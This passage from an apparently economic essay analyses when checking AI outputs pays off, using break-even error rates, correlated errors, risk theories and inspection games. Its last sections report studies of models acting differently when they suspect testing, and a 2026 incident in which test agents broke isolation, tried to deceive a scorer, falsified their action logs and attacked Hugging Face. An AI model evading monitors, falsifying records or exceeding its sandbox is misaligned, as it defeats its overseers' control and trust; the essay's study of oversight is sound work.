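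Hiroki Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* makes a general argument about such shortages in fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent examination, litigation and peer review. Reviewers can do their job properly only if the number of submissions, multiplied by the time each one needs, stays within the hours they have. If that load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows by a constant amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. If the load grows 30% a year and capacity doesn't otherwise increase, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth.

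Naito's evidence on volume is suggestive. In a study of more than two million preprints, authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. Japan's patent office received 2.7 times as many applications in December 2025 as in the month before, though a single month doesn't establish a trend. Research on patent examiners gives better evidence of how overload affects checking. When examiners were promoted and had less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less often valid. Lack of time apparently lowered d even though AI was not involved.

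Naito answers the objection that better AI will make review easier with an example in which applications triple, their error rate halves, and harmful approvals therefore rise by half. That is correct if reviewers catch the same share of errors as before, and the increase is larger if they run out of time. But useful approvals may triple too, so the public isn't necessarily worse off. The example also leaves the break-even rate unchanged, and halving the error rate halves the return on each check, however many applications arrive.

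Naito proposes limiting reviewers' workload rather than judging the content of submissions. An agency would cap its reviewers' hours and score each submission by countable features, such as claims and pages. If a submission was unusually demanding or exceeded a person's allowance, a verified person would have to spend time waiting. In a simulation, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, but the advantage usually disappeared if the score lost its effect within about six years. Naito assumed the parameters and describes the framework as uncalibrated. A cap could restore worthwhile checks that nobody has time to make, but it would not restore checks that are no longer worthwhile because errors are too rare.

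### When the easy errors disappear first

As an AI improves, its obvious errors may disappear sooner than its subtle ones. The detection rate d then falls even if the reviewer is as skilled and attentive as before. Say the clerk finds 95% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. In 10,000 payments, the old system makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and she finds 88.5% of them. The new system makes one obvious error and nine subtle ones, and she finds 36.5% of them. Checking a payment costs $5 but now avoids an expected loss of only $3.65, so it is no longer worthwhile. At her old detection rate, the check would have avoided $8.85 and still been worthwhile.

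Subtle errors may also take longer to find. If d halves from 0.8 to 0.4 and c doubles from $5 to $10, the break-even rate becomes

p* = $10 / (0.4 × $10,000) = 0.25%,

or 1 in 400, four times the original rate. At an error rate of 0.1%, the clerk used to gain $3 from each check and now loses $6. It might seem that harder errors call for more careful checking, but they also make each minute of checking less productive.

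Omissions show how the remaining errors could be harder to find. Naito cites a study of clinical documentation in which AI summaries contained invented material in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A doctor can look up each statement in a summary, but she has to read the record itself to notice that something is missing. People also miss errors that are easy to check. Naito describes a lawsuit in which a lawyer and then a trial court overlooked citations to nonexistent cases, which they could have discovered by looking them up. The trial court relied on the citations in an order that an appeal court later vacated. Low catch rates therefore don't prove that the remaining errors are harder to find. A better AI could also remove subtle errors first, for example by using a calculator for sums it used to get slightly wrong.

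### The gap between doing and verifying

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply rising verification costs to the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most mental work. Their model gives each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

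w·t/S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the outcome emerges, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. People can afford to verify a task if this cost is below a budget B, the most they are willing to pay for safety.

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share people can afford to verify. If people can afford to verify 40% of all tasks, the gap is −10 percentage points when AI is cheaper for 30% of all tasks and 50 points when it is cheaper for 90%. A negative gap doesn't guarantee safety, because the tasks people can verify may not be the ones AI can do. Catalini and colleagues therefore also identify a "runaway risk zone" of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms profit from using AI on these tasks even though nobody checks the results.

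The model also implies that verification can become more expensive as AI spreads, because experts gain experience by doing routine work and AI takes over that work. In the long run, experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If that time halves and wages stay the same, experience halves and the cost of verification doubles, which is one way the clerk's check could go from $5 to $10.

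The budget B corresponds to p·d·L, the expected loss that a check avoids. But the core model treats B as given while AI improves, whereas p·d·L shrinks as errors become rarer. People in the model stop verifying because it costs too much, while in the basic argument they stop even if it remains cheap, because there are too few errors to find. If both happen, checking stops sooner than it would for either reason alone. The model also assumes that only verified AI work adds to productive output, which is reasonable for work nobody can trust but undervalues a system whose unchecked payments are right 9,999 times in 10,000.

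Catalini and colleagues estimate none of this from data. They take wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and the gap widens because they assume computing power grows faster than people's ability to verify. The evidence they cite comes from other researchers. One study found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the idea that fewer people are getting early experience, but it doesn't measure the cost of checking. They also make that cost proportional to t, reasoning that whoever approves the work carries the risk until the truth comes out. This is questionable because a creditor may take months to complain about a wrong payment that the clerk could have spotted in minutes by looking at the invoice.

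### One error in many places

The calculations so far treat each error as separate, but copies of one system can make the same mistake for many users. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes a 2021 analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. For example, a supplier might change its invoice layout, causing the AI used by 1,000 firms to misread the account number. If one clerk notices and the developer fixes the problem before the other firms pay, her check protects all of them.

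At an error rate of 0.01%, her check costs $5 and avoids an expected loss of 80 cents for her own firm. If all 1,000 firms would make the same error, it avoids an expected loss of $800 across all of them. For N firms, the gain from the check is p·d·N·L − c, and the break-even error rate is c/(d·N·L). With 1,000 firms, the break-even rate is one error in 1.6 million.

Not every firm should check, because a second clerk helps only if the first one missed the error. If clerks miss errors independently, the second check avoids an expected loss of $160, the third $32, the fourth $6.40 and the fifth $1.28. The firms should jointly pay for four checks, but they would make none if each acted separately.

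Even if an error at one firm has only a 1% chance of occurring at each of the other 999, a check avoids an expected loss of $8.79 across all the firms, which is more than the check costs.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that, on 50 forecasting questions, the correlation between the errors of two copies of the same model was about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Ten copies were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters, since 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) is 1.4. Because copies share errors, they give poor second opinions, but a correction to one copy is also more useful to users of the others.

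Different models share errors too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that the amount of excess agreement depends on what researchers count as independence, since many models may fail on a question simply because it is hard. The reason for a shared error matters less to the value of a check, because correcting the answer to a hard question helps everyone who received the wrong one. However, a single forecasting agent was wrong about three times in ten, so the correlation may be quite different for errors that occur once in 10,000 outputs.

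The shared benefit also depends on timing. If all 1,000 payments go out in the same minute, the clerk discovers the error too late to stop them. The firms then suffer their losses together, and the average loss understates the harm if the combined damage has no clear upper bound. Even when there is time, she spends $5 to save her own firm 80 cents, and each firm would prefer that another firm check. The developer or an industry body might have to pay for the checking.

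A single firm with 20,000 payments a day doesn't have this problem, because it gets the whole benefit of its own checks. If the same error recurs among its payments and finding it once lets the firm correct the rest, higher volume does lower its break-even rate.

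## Unknown error rates and catastrophic losses

The clerk can stop checking once fewer than one payment in 1,600 is wrong, but she doesn't know the error rate and has to estimate it from the AI's record. A record without errors is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. Her calculation also treats a small chance of a large loss as no worse than a certain loss of the average amount, which someone who could be ruined by the large loss might reasonably reject.

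### What a clean record proves

If a reviewer checks 100 of an AI's payments and finds no errors, she still can't rule out an error rate of 1%. An AI with that error rate would get 100 payments in a row right 37% of the time.

Under the statistical "rule of three", if n outputs contain no errors, one can claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the error rate is p, the chance that n outputs are all correct is (1 − p)^n, or roughly exp(−n·p), which drops to 5% when n·p is about 3. At any higher error rate, at least one error would have turned up more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, credits the rule to Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A surgeon whose first 30 operations with a new technique went without complications can claim only that complications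 occur in fewer than about 10% of cases.

The clerk's break-even error rate is 0.0625%, so she would need 3/0.000625, or 4,800, clean payments if she caught every error. She misses one error in five, so she needs 6,000. If she finds a single error, she needs about 9,500 checks in total. Even a system that errs once in 10,000 payments, far less often than the break-even rate, would get through 6,000 of her checks without a detected error only 62% of the time.

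Her record is evidence about p·d, the chance that a check finds an error, and checking stops being worthwhile when p·d falls below c/L. She therefore needs 3L/c clean checks, however good she is at spotting errors. Together they cost 3L, which for the clerk is $30,000, or three times the loss from one bad payment. But a clean record shows only that her own checks aren't worth making. If she really catches one error in five, 6,000 clean checks are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.25%, and a better method of checking might still be worth paying for.

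A firm that has checked every payment from the start collects this record with no extra checking, but this takes ten years if the firm makes 50 payments a month.

Lijo made the same calculation for his example of AI drafts, where checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%. Establishing that the error rate is that low takes 352 clean audits. He argued that checking, not leaderboard results, is what justifies giving an AI autonomy. The figure of 352 assumes that an audit finds every error. The quick reviews that his model recommends for a fairly accurate AI are much weaker evidence. At an error rate of 1%, the recommended review finds only 15% of errors, so supporting the same claim would take about 2,300 clean reviews.

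### Best estimates and cautious ones

A 95% bound is stricter than the basic argument requires. The expected gain from a check depends on the average of the error rates the clerk considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she starts by treating every value of p·d as equally likely, the chance that her next check finds an error is 1/(n + 2) after n clean checks. That chance falls to c/L, or 1 in 2,000, after 1,998 clean checks, compared with 6,000 under the 95% bound. With the Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, it takes only 999.

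Both starting points are supposed to represent having no information, yet one requires twice as many checks as the other. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn about such conflicts and recommend using whatever is known. They add that using 95% upper bounds to be conservative can backfire when the bounds are used in later decisions.

Suppose the clerk's best estimate of the error rate is 0.1%, but she uses 1% to be safe when judging ambiguous discrepancies. In the earlier bell-curve example, she would then flag 9% of correct payments instead of 0.6%. Catching more errors would save about $4 per payment, but the additional false corrections would cost about $17.

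She has a good reason to keep checking somewhat past the point where her best estimate reaches break-even, because she also learns from each check about all the payments still to come. If she finds an error, she learns that she was about to trust a system that didn't deserve it. This information is worth more to a firm that expects to make 100,000 more payments than to one expecting 100.

### When the record stops applying

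The rule of three assumes that every output has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If 5% of the firm's payments go to new suppliers, only about 300 of the 6,000 clean checks covered such payments. That supports only the claim that fewer than about 1.25% of payments to new suppliers are wrong. If the firm expands and half of its payments go to new suppliers, its record no longer justifies skipping the checks. Relying on the record also assumes that the AI errs as often when unwatched as when watched, which may be false.

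A new version of the model raises the same problem for every payment at once. Suppose the old version erred once in 10,000 payments, and the firm thinks an update may have raised the error rate to 1%. Checking is worthwhile again if the chance of this is more than about 5.3%, or one in 19. The firm doesn't have to repeat all 6,000 checks. If it starts by putting the chance at 10%, fewer than 90 checks without an error bring it below 5.3%, because a system with a 1% error rate would probably have made a mistake by then. The firm needs many more checks to detect a smaller deterioration, such as errors becoming ten times as common instead of a hundred times.

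### Attitudes to risk

Expected utility theory already makes some allowance for ruin, because it multiplies each outcome's probability by the outcome's value to the person, not by its dollar amount. Suppose the firm has $10,500 and the value of money to it rises with the logarithm of its wealth, a standard assumption. A $10,000 loss then counts for about three times its dollar amount, and the break-even rate falls from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 5,100.

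The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, the rational pursuit of one's goals, and lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Lara Buchak (2017) argues that a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities imply. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Expected utility is the special case r(x) = x. In her example, a start-up job has an expected utility of 4.01 and a dull, stable job has a utility of 4. With r(x) = x², the start-up job has a value of 3.10, so the person should take the stable job.

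With that function, an act's value is the average outcome of the worse of two independent tries. An unchecked payment is wrong in at least one of two tries with probability 2p − p², which is almost exactly 2p when errors are rare. The clerk's gain from a check becomes about 2p·d·L − c, and her break-even error rate halves to 1 in 3,200.

A more risk-averse clerk would keep checking for longer. With r(x) = 1 − √(1 − x), a loss with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of one in a thousand, and she should check until the error rate is about 1 in 1.2 million. But Buchak's theory, as stated in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026), requires r to be continuous, so the weight on the bad outcome must shrink to zero as its probability does. For any fixed L and c, the weight eventually becomes too small to justify the check, and she stops.

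These figures apply to a single payment. If the firm judges a whole year's payments together, good and bad luck partly cancel out and its attitude to risk matters less. At an error rate of 0.01%, it expects ten errors in 100,000 payments. Under r(x) = x², these count as about 12 errors, rather than the 20 they would count as if the firm judged each payment separately.

Buchak's theory is normative: it concerns how people should choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe how people do choose. From the choices of 25 people they estimated that a loss with probability p gets the weight

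w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

with a median δ of 0.69. A 0.1% chance of a loss then counts as about 0.84%. The participants also felt large losses less than proportionally, which partly offsets the extra weight. With both effects, a clerk like the median participant would check until the error rate fell to about 1 in 9,000.

| How the clerk weighs the risk | Error rate at which she stops |
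|---|---|
| Expected dollars | 1 in 1,600 |
| Risk-weighted, r(x) = x² | 1 in 3,200 |
| Expected utility, for the firm with $10,500 | about 1 in 5,100 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Risk-weighted, r(x) = 1 − √(1 − x) | about 1 in 1.2 million |

The fourth row is an extrapolation, because Tversky and Kahneman said their formula fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the smallest probability they tested was 1%. The answers at 1% were inconsistent. The median participant valued a 1% chance of losing $400 like a sure loss of $14, but a 1% chance of losing $200 like a sure loss of only $3. Tversky and Kahneman also told people the probabilities, whereas a clerk who has never seen the AI fail may treat the chance of an error as zero. Evidence that people overweight small risks also doesn't show that they should.

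### Very large losses

Even a very large L only lowers the break-even rate. Suppose an AI system adjusts the controls of a chemical plant 1,000 times a year, and a wrong adjustment causes $10 billion of damage. An engineer can check an adjustment for $500 and finds 80% of errors. The break-even error rate is

p* = $500 / (0.8 × $10 billion) = 0.00000625%,

or 1 in 16 million. If the plant's owner knew that the system erred once in a billion adjustments, each check would save $8 on average and the owner should not pay $500 for it.

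If a check costs c and an error loses L, the owner needs 3L/c checks without an error to show, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below c/L. That is 60 million checks, which would take 60,000 years and cost $30 billion. The owner must therefore rely on something other than the record, such as an engineering argument that the system is safe, and that argument may be wrong.

A little doubt about the error rate is enough to justify checking. Say the owner is 99% sure that the rate is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is really one in 100,000. A check then saves about $800 on average, nearly all of it because of the 1% chance. Ten years of checks that found no errors would only reduce the owner's doubt from 1% to 0.92%, because even the worse system would probably make no errors in 10,000 adjustments. A check would still save about $750. Checking would stop being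 worthwhile only after another 51 years without an error.

Because the stakes are high, the break-even error rate is so low that experience can't show the system has reached it. An owner who has never seen an error can still have good reason to pay for checks, provided that the doubt about the system is reasonable and the engineer would catch the kind of error that matters.

### Losses without a known limit

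The plant example assumed a known loss of $10 billion. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that when nobody can put a limit on how bad a disaster could be, the expected loss may be unlimited. If so, checking would remain worthwhile at any error rate above zero, because p·d·L would always exceed c.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" concerns how much a society should give up now to have a little more to consume in an uncertain future. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If people know how wide the curve is, the answer is finite. But they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and allowing for the uncertainty of that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely. The probability of a disaster then falls only as a power of its size, while the value of having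 a little more in that disaster rises exponentially. For large enough disasters, the value rises faster than the probability falls, so the average value is infinite however many observations people have.

He didn't take the infinity literally. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption, using a number λ that expresses how much consumption a society would trade for a lower risk of its own destruction. With his other assumptions, the society would give up a share

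q·λ / (1 + q·λ)

of its consumption to remove a probability q of destruction. If λ is 1,000 and q is 0.5%, that is 83% of everything it consumes. At a probability of one in a million, it is 0.1%. A finite λ therefore restores a point at which protection costs more than it is worth. But the location of that point depends on λ, and Weitzman's complaint was that nobody knows how large λ should be.

The theorem doesn't apply to the clerk, because a wrong payment puts only part of the firm's money at risk. Weitzman exempted cases where exposure is limited in this way. He included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible global disasters, but thought climate change was more worrying than the others.

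William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the result requires the harm from losing everything to be infinite, as well as the possibility of unlikely disasters. He considered infinite harm unrealistic. A society that believed in it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact were 10 to the power of minus one million. Real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when preventing them would be ruinous.

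He also looked for evidence of such extreme risks in the economic declines of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Very deep declines were too rare to produce an infinite expected loss unless people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman had assumed. This is weaker evidence against disasters of a new kind, since we can learn little about them from past wars and slumps. Limiting the possible harm doesn't resolve the problem either, because Weitzman had already imposed a limit and his answer still depended on λ.

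Nordhaus suggested a test that a firm could apply to its own checks. The firm would include more and more extreme events in its calculation and see whether the best policy stops changing. In the table, an error costs at least $1,000, and the chance that it costs more than x dollars is (1,000/x)^1.5 in one case and (1,000/x)^0.5 in the other. A check costs $5 and finds 80% of errors. The calculation counts any loss above the limit as equal to the limit.

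| Largest loss counted | Break-even rate, exponent 1.5 | Break-even rate, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 470 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 480 | 1 in 320,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 480 | 1 in 10 million |

The firm can ignore disasters above $1 million if the larger exponent holds, but with the smaller one its decision depends almost entirely on the largest loss it considers. A company that has only $1 million to lose would stop checking at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, even though its errors could do far more damage to other people.

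Nordhaus also pointed out that a disaster matters to a policy only if the policy can prevent it. Likewise, if the engineer at the chemical plant would never notice the kind of error that would destroy the plant, d is zero for that error, and her check isn't worth $500 however large L is.

### Maximin and precaution

Some people would rather avoid probabilities altogether when the stakes are this high. They can use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to Easwaran, this rule is most natural for someone who has no view about how likely the outcomes are. He also shows that Buchak's theory can't produce maximin preferences with ordinary risk functions, because the worst outcome would need infinite weight.

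Under maximin, the clerk should check a payment only if checks never miss an error. If she skips the check, she can lose at most $10,000. If she checks and misses an error, she loses $10,000 plus the $5 she spent on the check. Maximin therefore rules out checking, however likely an error is. If checks were perfect, it would require her to check every payment, even if only one in a trillion contained an error and each check cost $9,000.

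A milder rule applies the caution to the error rate. The clerk acts as if the true error rate were the highest one her evidence hasn't ruled out. This uses the rule of three as a decision rule, so she checks until she has 6,000 clean results and then stops. The rule is sensible for the payments, but at the chemical plant it requires the same 60,000 years of checks.

Precautionary rules have a similar problem. A rule that requires a check whenever an error could conceivably lead to a catastrophe would apply to almost every email or line of code, because a long enough chain of accidents could connect it to one. Weitzman described his theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" and asked whether it would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. He also asked how to compare the worst risks of climate change with those of its proposed remedies, such as nuclear power. Checking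 can do harm too, since an engineer who wrongly rejects an emergency adjustment could cause the accident she is trying to prevent. A rule that forbids any risk of catastrophe would then forbid both checking and not checking. Weitzman proposed judging case by case how much people know and how far the damage could spread.

Whether people can recover from an error matters as much as its size. The clerk can stop checking payments and wait for complaints. If an update raises the error rate to 1%, a bad payment will almost certainly go out within the next 300 or so payments. The clerk can start checking again once the creditor complains, by which time the firm will have lost $10,000 or perhaps a few times that. The owner of the chemical plant can't learn this way, because the first error to get through may destroy the plant. Any warning has to come from checking adjustments before they take effect,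 or from running tests where an error does no harm.

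## Errors that depend on whether anyone is checking

In the calculations so far, errors are accidents. The AI misreads one invoice in 10,000 whether or not the clerk is looking, so her checks can catch errors but can't prevent them. But if someone would gain from a wrong payment, the error rate may depend on how often she checks. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, at first for arms control, and in their models checking doesn't fall to zero.

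### The inspection game

Suppose a supplier notices that the firm's AI overpays by $10,000 when an invoice has a certain misleading layout. Each time the supplier bills the firm, it can send a normal invoice or commit a violation by sending a misleading one. If nobody notices the violation, the supplier gains g. If the clerk catches it, the supplier loses b, perhaps because the firm cancels the contract.

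Let x be the probability that the clerk checks a payment. She catches a violation with probability x·d, so the supplier's expected gain from one is

(1 − x·d)·g − x·d·b.

The expected gain from a violation is zero when the chance of being caught, x·d, equals g/(g + b), where g is the gain if the violation goes uncaught and b is the loss if it is caught. If g is 1 and b is 9, violations stop being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 10%. A clerk who spots four in five of the wrong payments she checks (d = 0.8) has to check 12.5% of payments (x = 0.125) to reach that threshold.

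Her own calculation is the same as before: checking is worthwhile only if more than 0.0625% of payments are wrong.

If she checks everything, the supplier doesn't cheat and her checks are wasted. If she therefore stops, the supplier starts cheating, so she has reason to check again. The only equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, is for both to choose at random. She checks with probability g/((g + b)·d), or 12.5%, and the supplier cheats with probability c/(d·L), or 0.0625%.

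The violation rate settles at the break-even error rate p*, because the supplier cheats more when the clerk relaxes and less when she becomes stricter. In the basic argument, by contrast, an improving AI's error rate eventually falls below p*.

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) worked out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, including applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same 10% threshold for a state that has signed an arms treaty, if its gains and losses are in the same proportion. His basic treaty model leaves out the cost of inspection, and the state complies once the chance of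 detection is high enough. Violations persist in the clerk's case because checks cost her something, which tempts her to skip them. False alarms have the same effect in Avenhaus's model, even when inspection is otherwise free.

A more accurate AI can result in more wrong payments here. Suppose every payment gives somebody an opportunity to cheat, and the AI also makes accidental errors in 0.1% of payments. Because of these accidents, the clerk checks every payment, which also deters all cheating. She misses a fifth of the accidental errors, so two payments in 10,000 go out wrong. If the accidental error rate then falls to 0.01%, accidents alone no longer justify her checks. Cheating begins and raises the total error rate to 0.0625%. She now catches only a tenth of the errors, so between five and six payments in 10,000 go out wrong. The firm's combined cost of checks and losses still falls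 slightly, from $7 to $6.25 per payment.

### Heavier penalties

In this game, punishing cheating more severely reduces checking and leaves the violation rate unchanged. The table shows the effect of raising the supplier's loss from being caught, with g still equal to 1. The last column applies if the firm can commit in advance to a check rate just above the one shown.

| Loss if caught (b) | Check rate | Violation rate in equilibrium | Firm's cost per payment in equilibrium | Firm's cost with a binding check rate |
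|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.0625% | $6.25 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 12.5% | 0.0625% | $6.25 | $0.63 |
| 99 | 1.25% | 0.0625% | $6.25 | $0.06 |

The violation rate depends on the clerk's costs, not the supplier's. If penalties rise, cheating probably drops at first, but the clerk then finds less and checks less often, and cheating returns to its old level. Cheaper checks reduce violations. At $2.50 a check, the violation rate halves and the check rate stays at 12.5%. Higher stakes also reduce violations, but the firm's equilibrium cost stays at c/d, or $6.25, whatever the value of L.

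The result changes if the checker collects the fine. Avenhaus models ticket inspectors on public transport, who check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. The share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1 per check, inspectors check 5% of passengers, and one in 60 passengers dodges the fare. Doubling the fine halves both shares, because each dodger an inspector catches then earns the transport company twice as much.

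Avenhaus took up the subject because Munich's treasurer had complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of the fare inspectors. In Avenhaus's model, fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. He suggested that the real fines fell short because regular dodgers recognized the inspectors in time, and because the inspectors didn't allow enough for differences in when and how often people travel. But fine revenue is also a doubtful measure of how well inspection works, since inspectors would collect no fines if they led every passenger to pay.

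### Announcing the checks

The firm can do much better if it commits to a check rate in advance and everyone believes the commitment. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analysed an inspector who can announce a random inspection schedule before the other side acts. The inspected party can't make a matching threat, because it has promised to comply and so can hardly announce that it will cheat.

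If the firm commits to checking slightly more than 12.5% of payments, the supplier never cheats, because cheating would lose it money on average. The firm pays about 63 cents per payment for the checks and loses nothing to cheating. Without the commitment, it would check about as often but lose a total of $6.25 per payment. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves the general result that the inspector commits to the same probability of inspection as in the ordinary equilibrium, and the inspected party complies, even though it would do equally well by cheating at exactly that probability. The inspector could stop any cheating by raising the probability very slightly.

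In practice the firm should leave a larger margin. If the check rate falls to 12% and the supplier finds out, cheating becomes profitable on every invoice. The firm is also unlikely to know g and b exactly. If a successful violation is worth 2 to the supplier instead of 1, the firm must check about 23% of payments. Checking 25% would cost $1.25 per payment, a fifth of the equilibrium cost.

If the firm also punishes suppliers for violations they didn't commit, compliance becomes less attractive and deterrence weakens. If 1% of checks produce false alarms, the required check rate rises only from 12.5% to 12.6%, but if 40% do, it rises to about 23%.

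The supplier also shouldn't be able to tell when the checks have run out. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections and the inspected party can count them. Once they run out, that party violates in every remaining period if it gains by doing so. Suppose the firm can make one perfect check in two days, and the supplier can profit from at most one violation. With g = 1 and b = 9, the firm should check on the first day with a probability of only 1/11 and otherwise save the check for the second. If the firm tossed a coin instead, it would use up the check on the first day half of the time, and a supplier that had waited could then cheat safely on the second. The firm can avoid this problem by deciding at random, independently for each payment, whether to check it, because then there is no quota to exhaust.

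### Checks that find nothing

When a commitment to checking successfully deters violations, the checks find none and start to seem unnecessary. After 48,000 payments, the clerk has made about 6,000 checks and found no violations. If errors were accidents, that would be just enough evidence to justify stopping. But she collected the evidence while the supplier expected checks, so she can't use it to tell whether the supplier is honest or would cheat if she stopped checking.

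Each of those checks also seems to have lost the firm $5, because the formula p·d·L − c leaves out the errors that checks prevent. Satterthwaite and Grad saw pressure on the supplier as an extra benefit of factory inspection, but in the inspection game that pressure is the whole return from checking.

The commitment is hard to keep because, once the supplier is complying, the firm would save money by quietly skipping the checks it promised. A manager looking to cut costs will notice that the checks never find anything. Von Stengel points out that an inspector without the power to commit would not inspect someone who complies. If the supplier expects the firm to skip the checks, announcing them will not deter it from cheating.

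The firm therefore needs something that makes the promise hard to break. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" that decides with a verifiable probability whether to inspect. The modern equivalent might be software that holds one payment in seven until someone has compared it with the invoice, or an outside auditor whose contract fixes the sampling rate. Neither helps if the clerk approves the held payments without looking, so someone still has to make sure she looks, for example by planting errors for her to find.

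### When an AI system might respond to checks

Errors can depend on checking even when the AI has no motives of its own. In the example, the supplier responds to the clerk's checks, and the AI is merely easy to fool. The same applies to anyone who can influence what an AI reads, such as a job applicant whose résumé an AI will screen. These people care about money and jobs, so checks can deter them if the firm can identify and punish those it catches.

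It is less clear whether AI systems behave differently when they expect to be checked. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this suspicion and more common when they reduced it. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognizing the tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) also reports that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations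 of being tested.

One would expect results like these from the inspection game, with x as the probability that the system assigns to being observed. They imply that an error rate measured in an obvious test may understate the rate in ordinary work. They also suggest that deterrence may take little checking, because a system that can't tell tests from real work has to treat real work as a possible test. But the experiments only compared more awareness with less. They didn't measure how conduct changes as the chance of detection rises from, say, 5% to 15%, which a firm would need to know to set its check rate.

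### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

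The agents' beliefs about checking shaped much of what they did. Within hours they found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks as instructed. According to the investigators, OpenAI's scoring would have accepted those answers. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had cheated. So instead of submitting the answers, they spent days looking for ways to deceive that scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

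The expectation of a check therefore prevented one violation, at least for a time, but led to a much more harmful one. The simple game can't represent this because it only allows complying or cheating, not cheating and hiding it. Suppose the supplier can halve the clerk's detection rate, from 0.8 to 0.4, by spending 0.2 on concealment. The firm then has to check 20% of payments instead of 12.5% to deter cheating, and this calculation doesn't account for any damage the concealment does.

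The agents' circumstances also made deterrence difficult. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so honest work would have earned them nothing. Others believed they had already disqualified themselves, and some of them volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the other agents useful information. In the game, a party with nothing to lose has a b of zero. A party that cares about its peers' success may cheat even when it expects to be caught.

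Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but only rarely about evading people. At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained falsified entries, though all those the investigators found were small tests. The agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer with the full record could also read their reasoning. Some agents had ethical objections. One vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the other agent dropped the idea. Such objections rarely limited what the agents did, and none led an agent to alert a human.

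The agents knew they were being tested, so awareness of testing doesn't always improve behaviour. Here it seems to have made them focus on whatever they thought would determine their score.

The incident is limited evidence about everyday AI use. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and all of them were working on hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off. The investigators did not carefully examine the agents' final submissions, so it is unclear how long the imaginary scorer would have deterred them. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, using one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

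### Accidents and penalties

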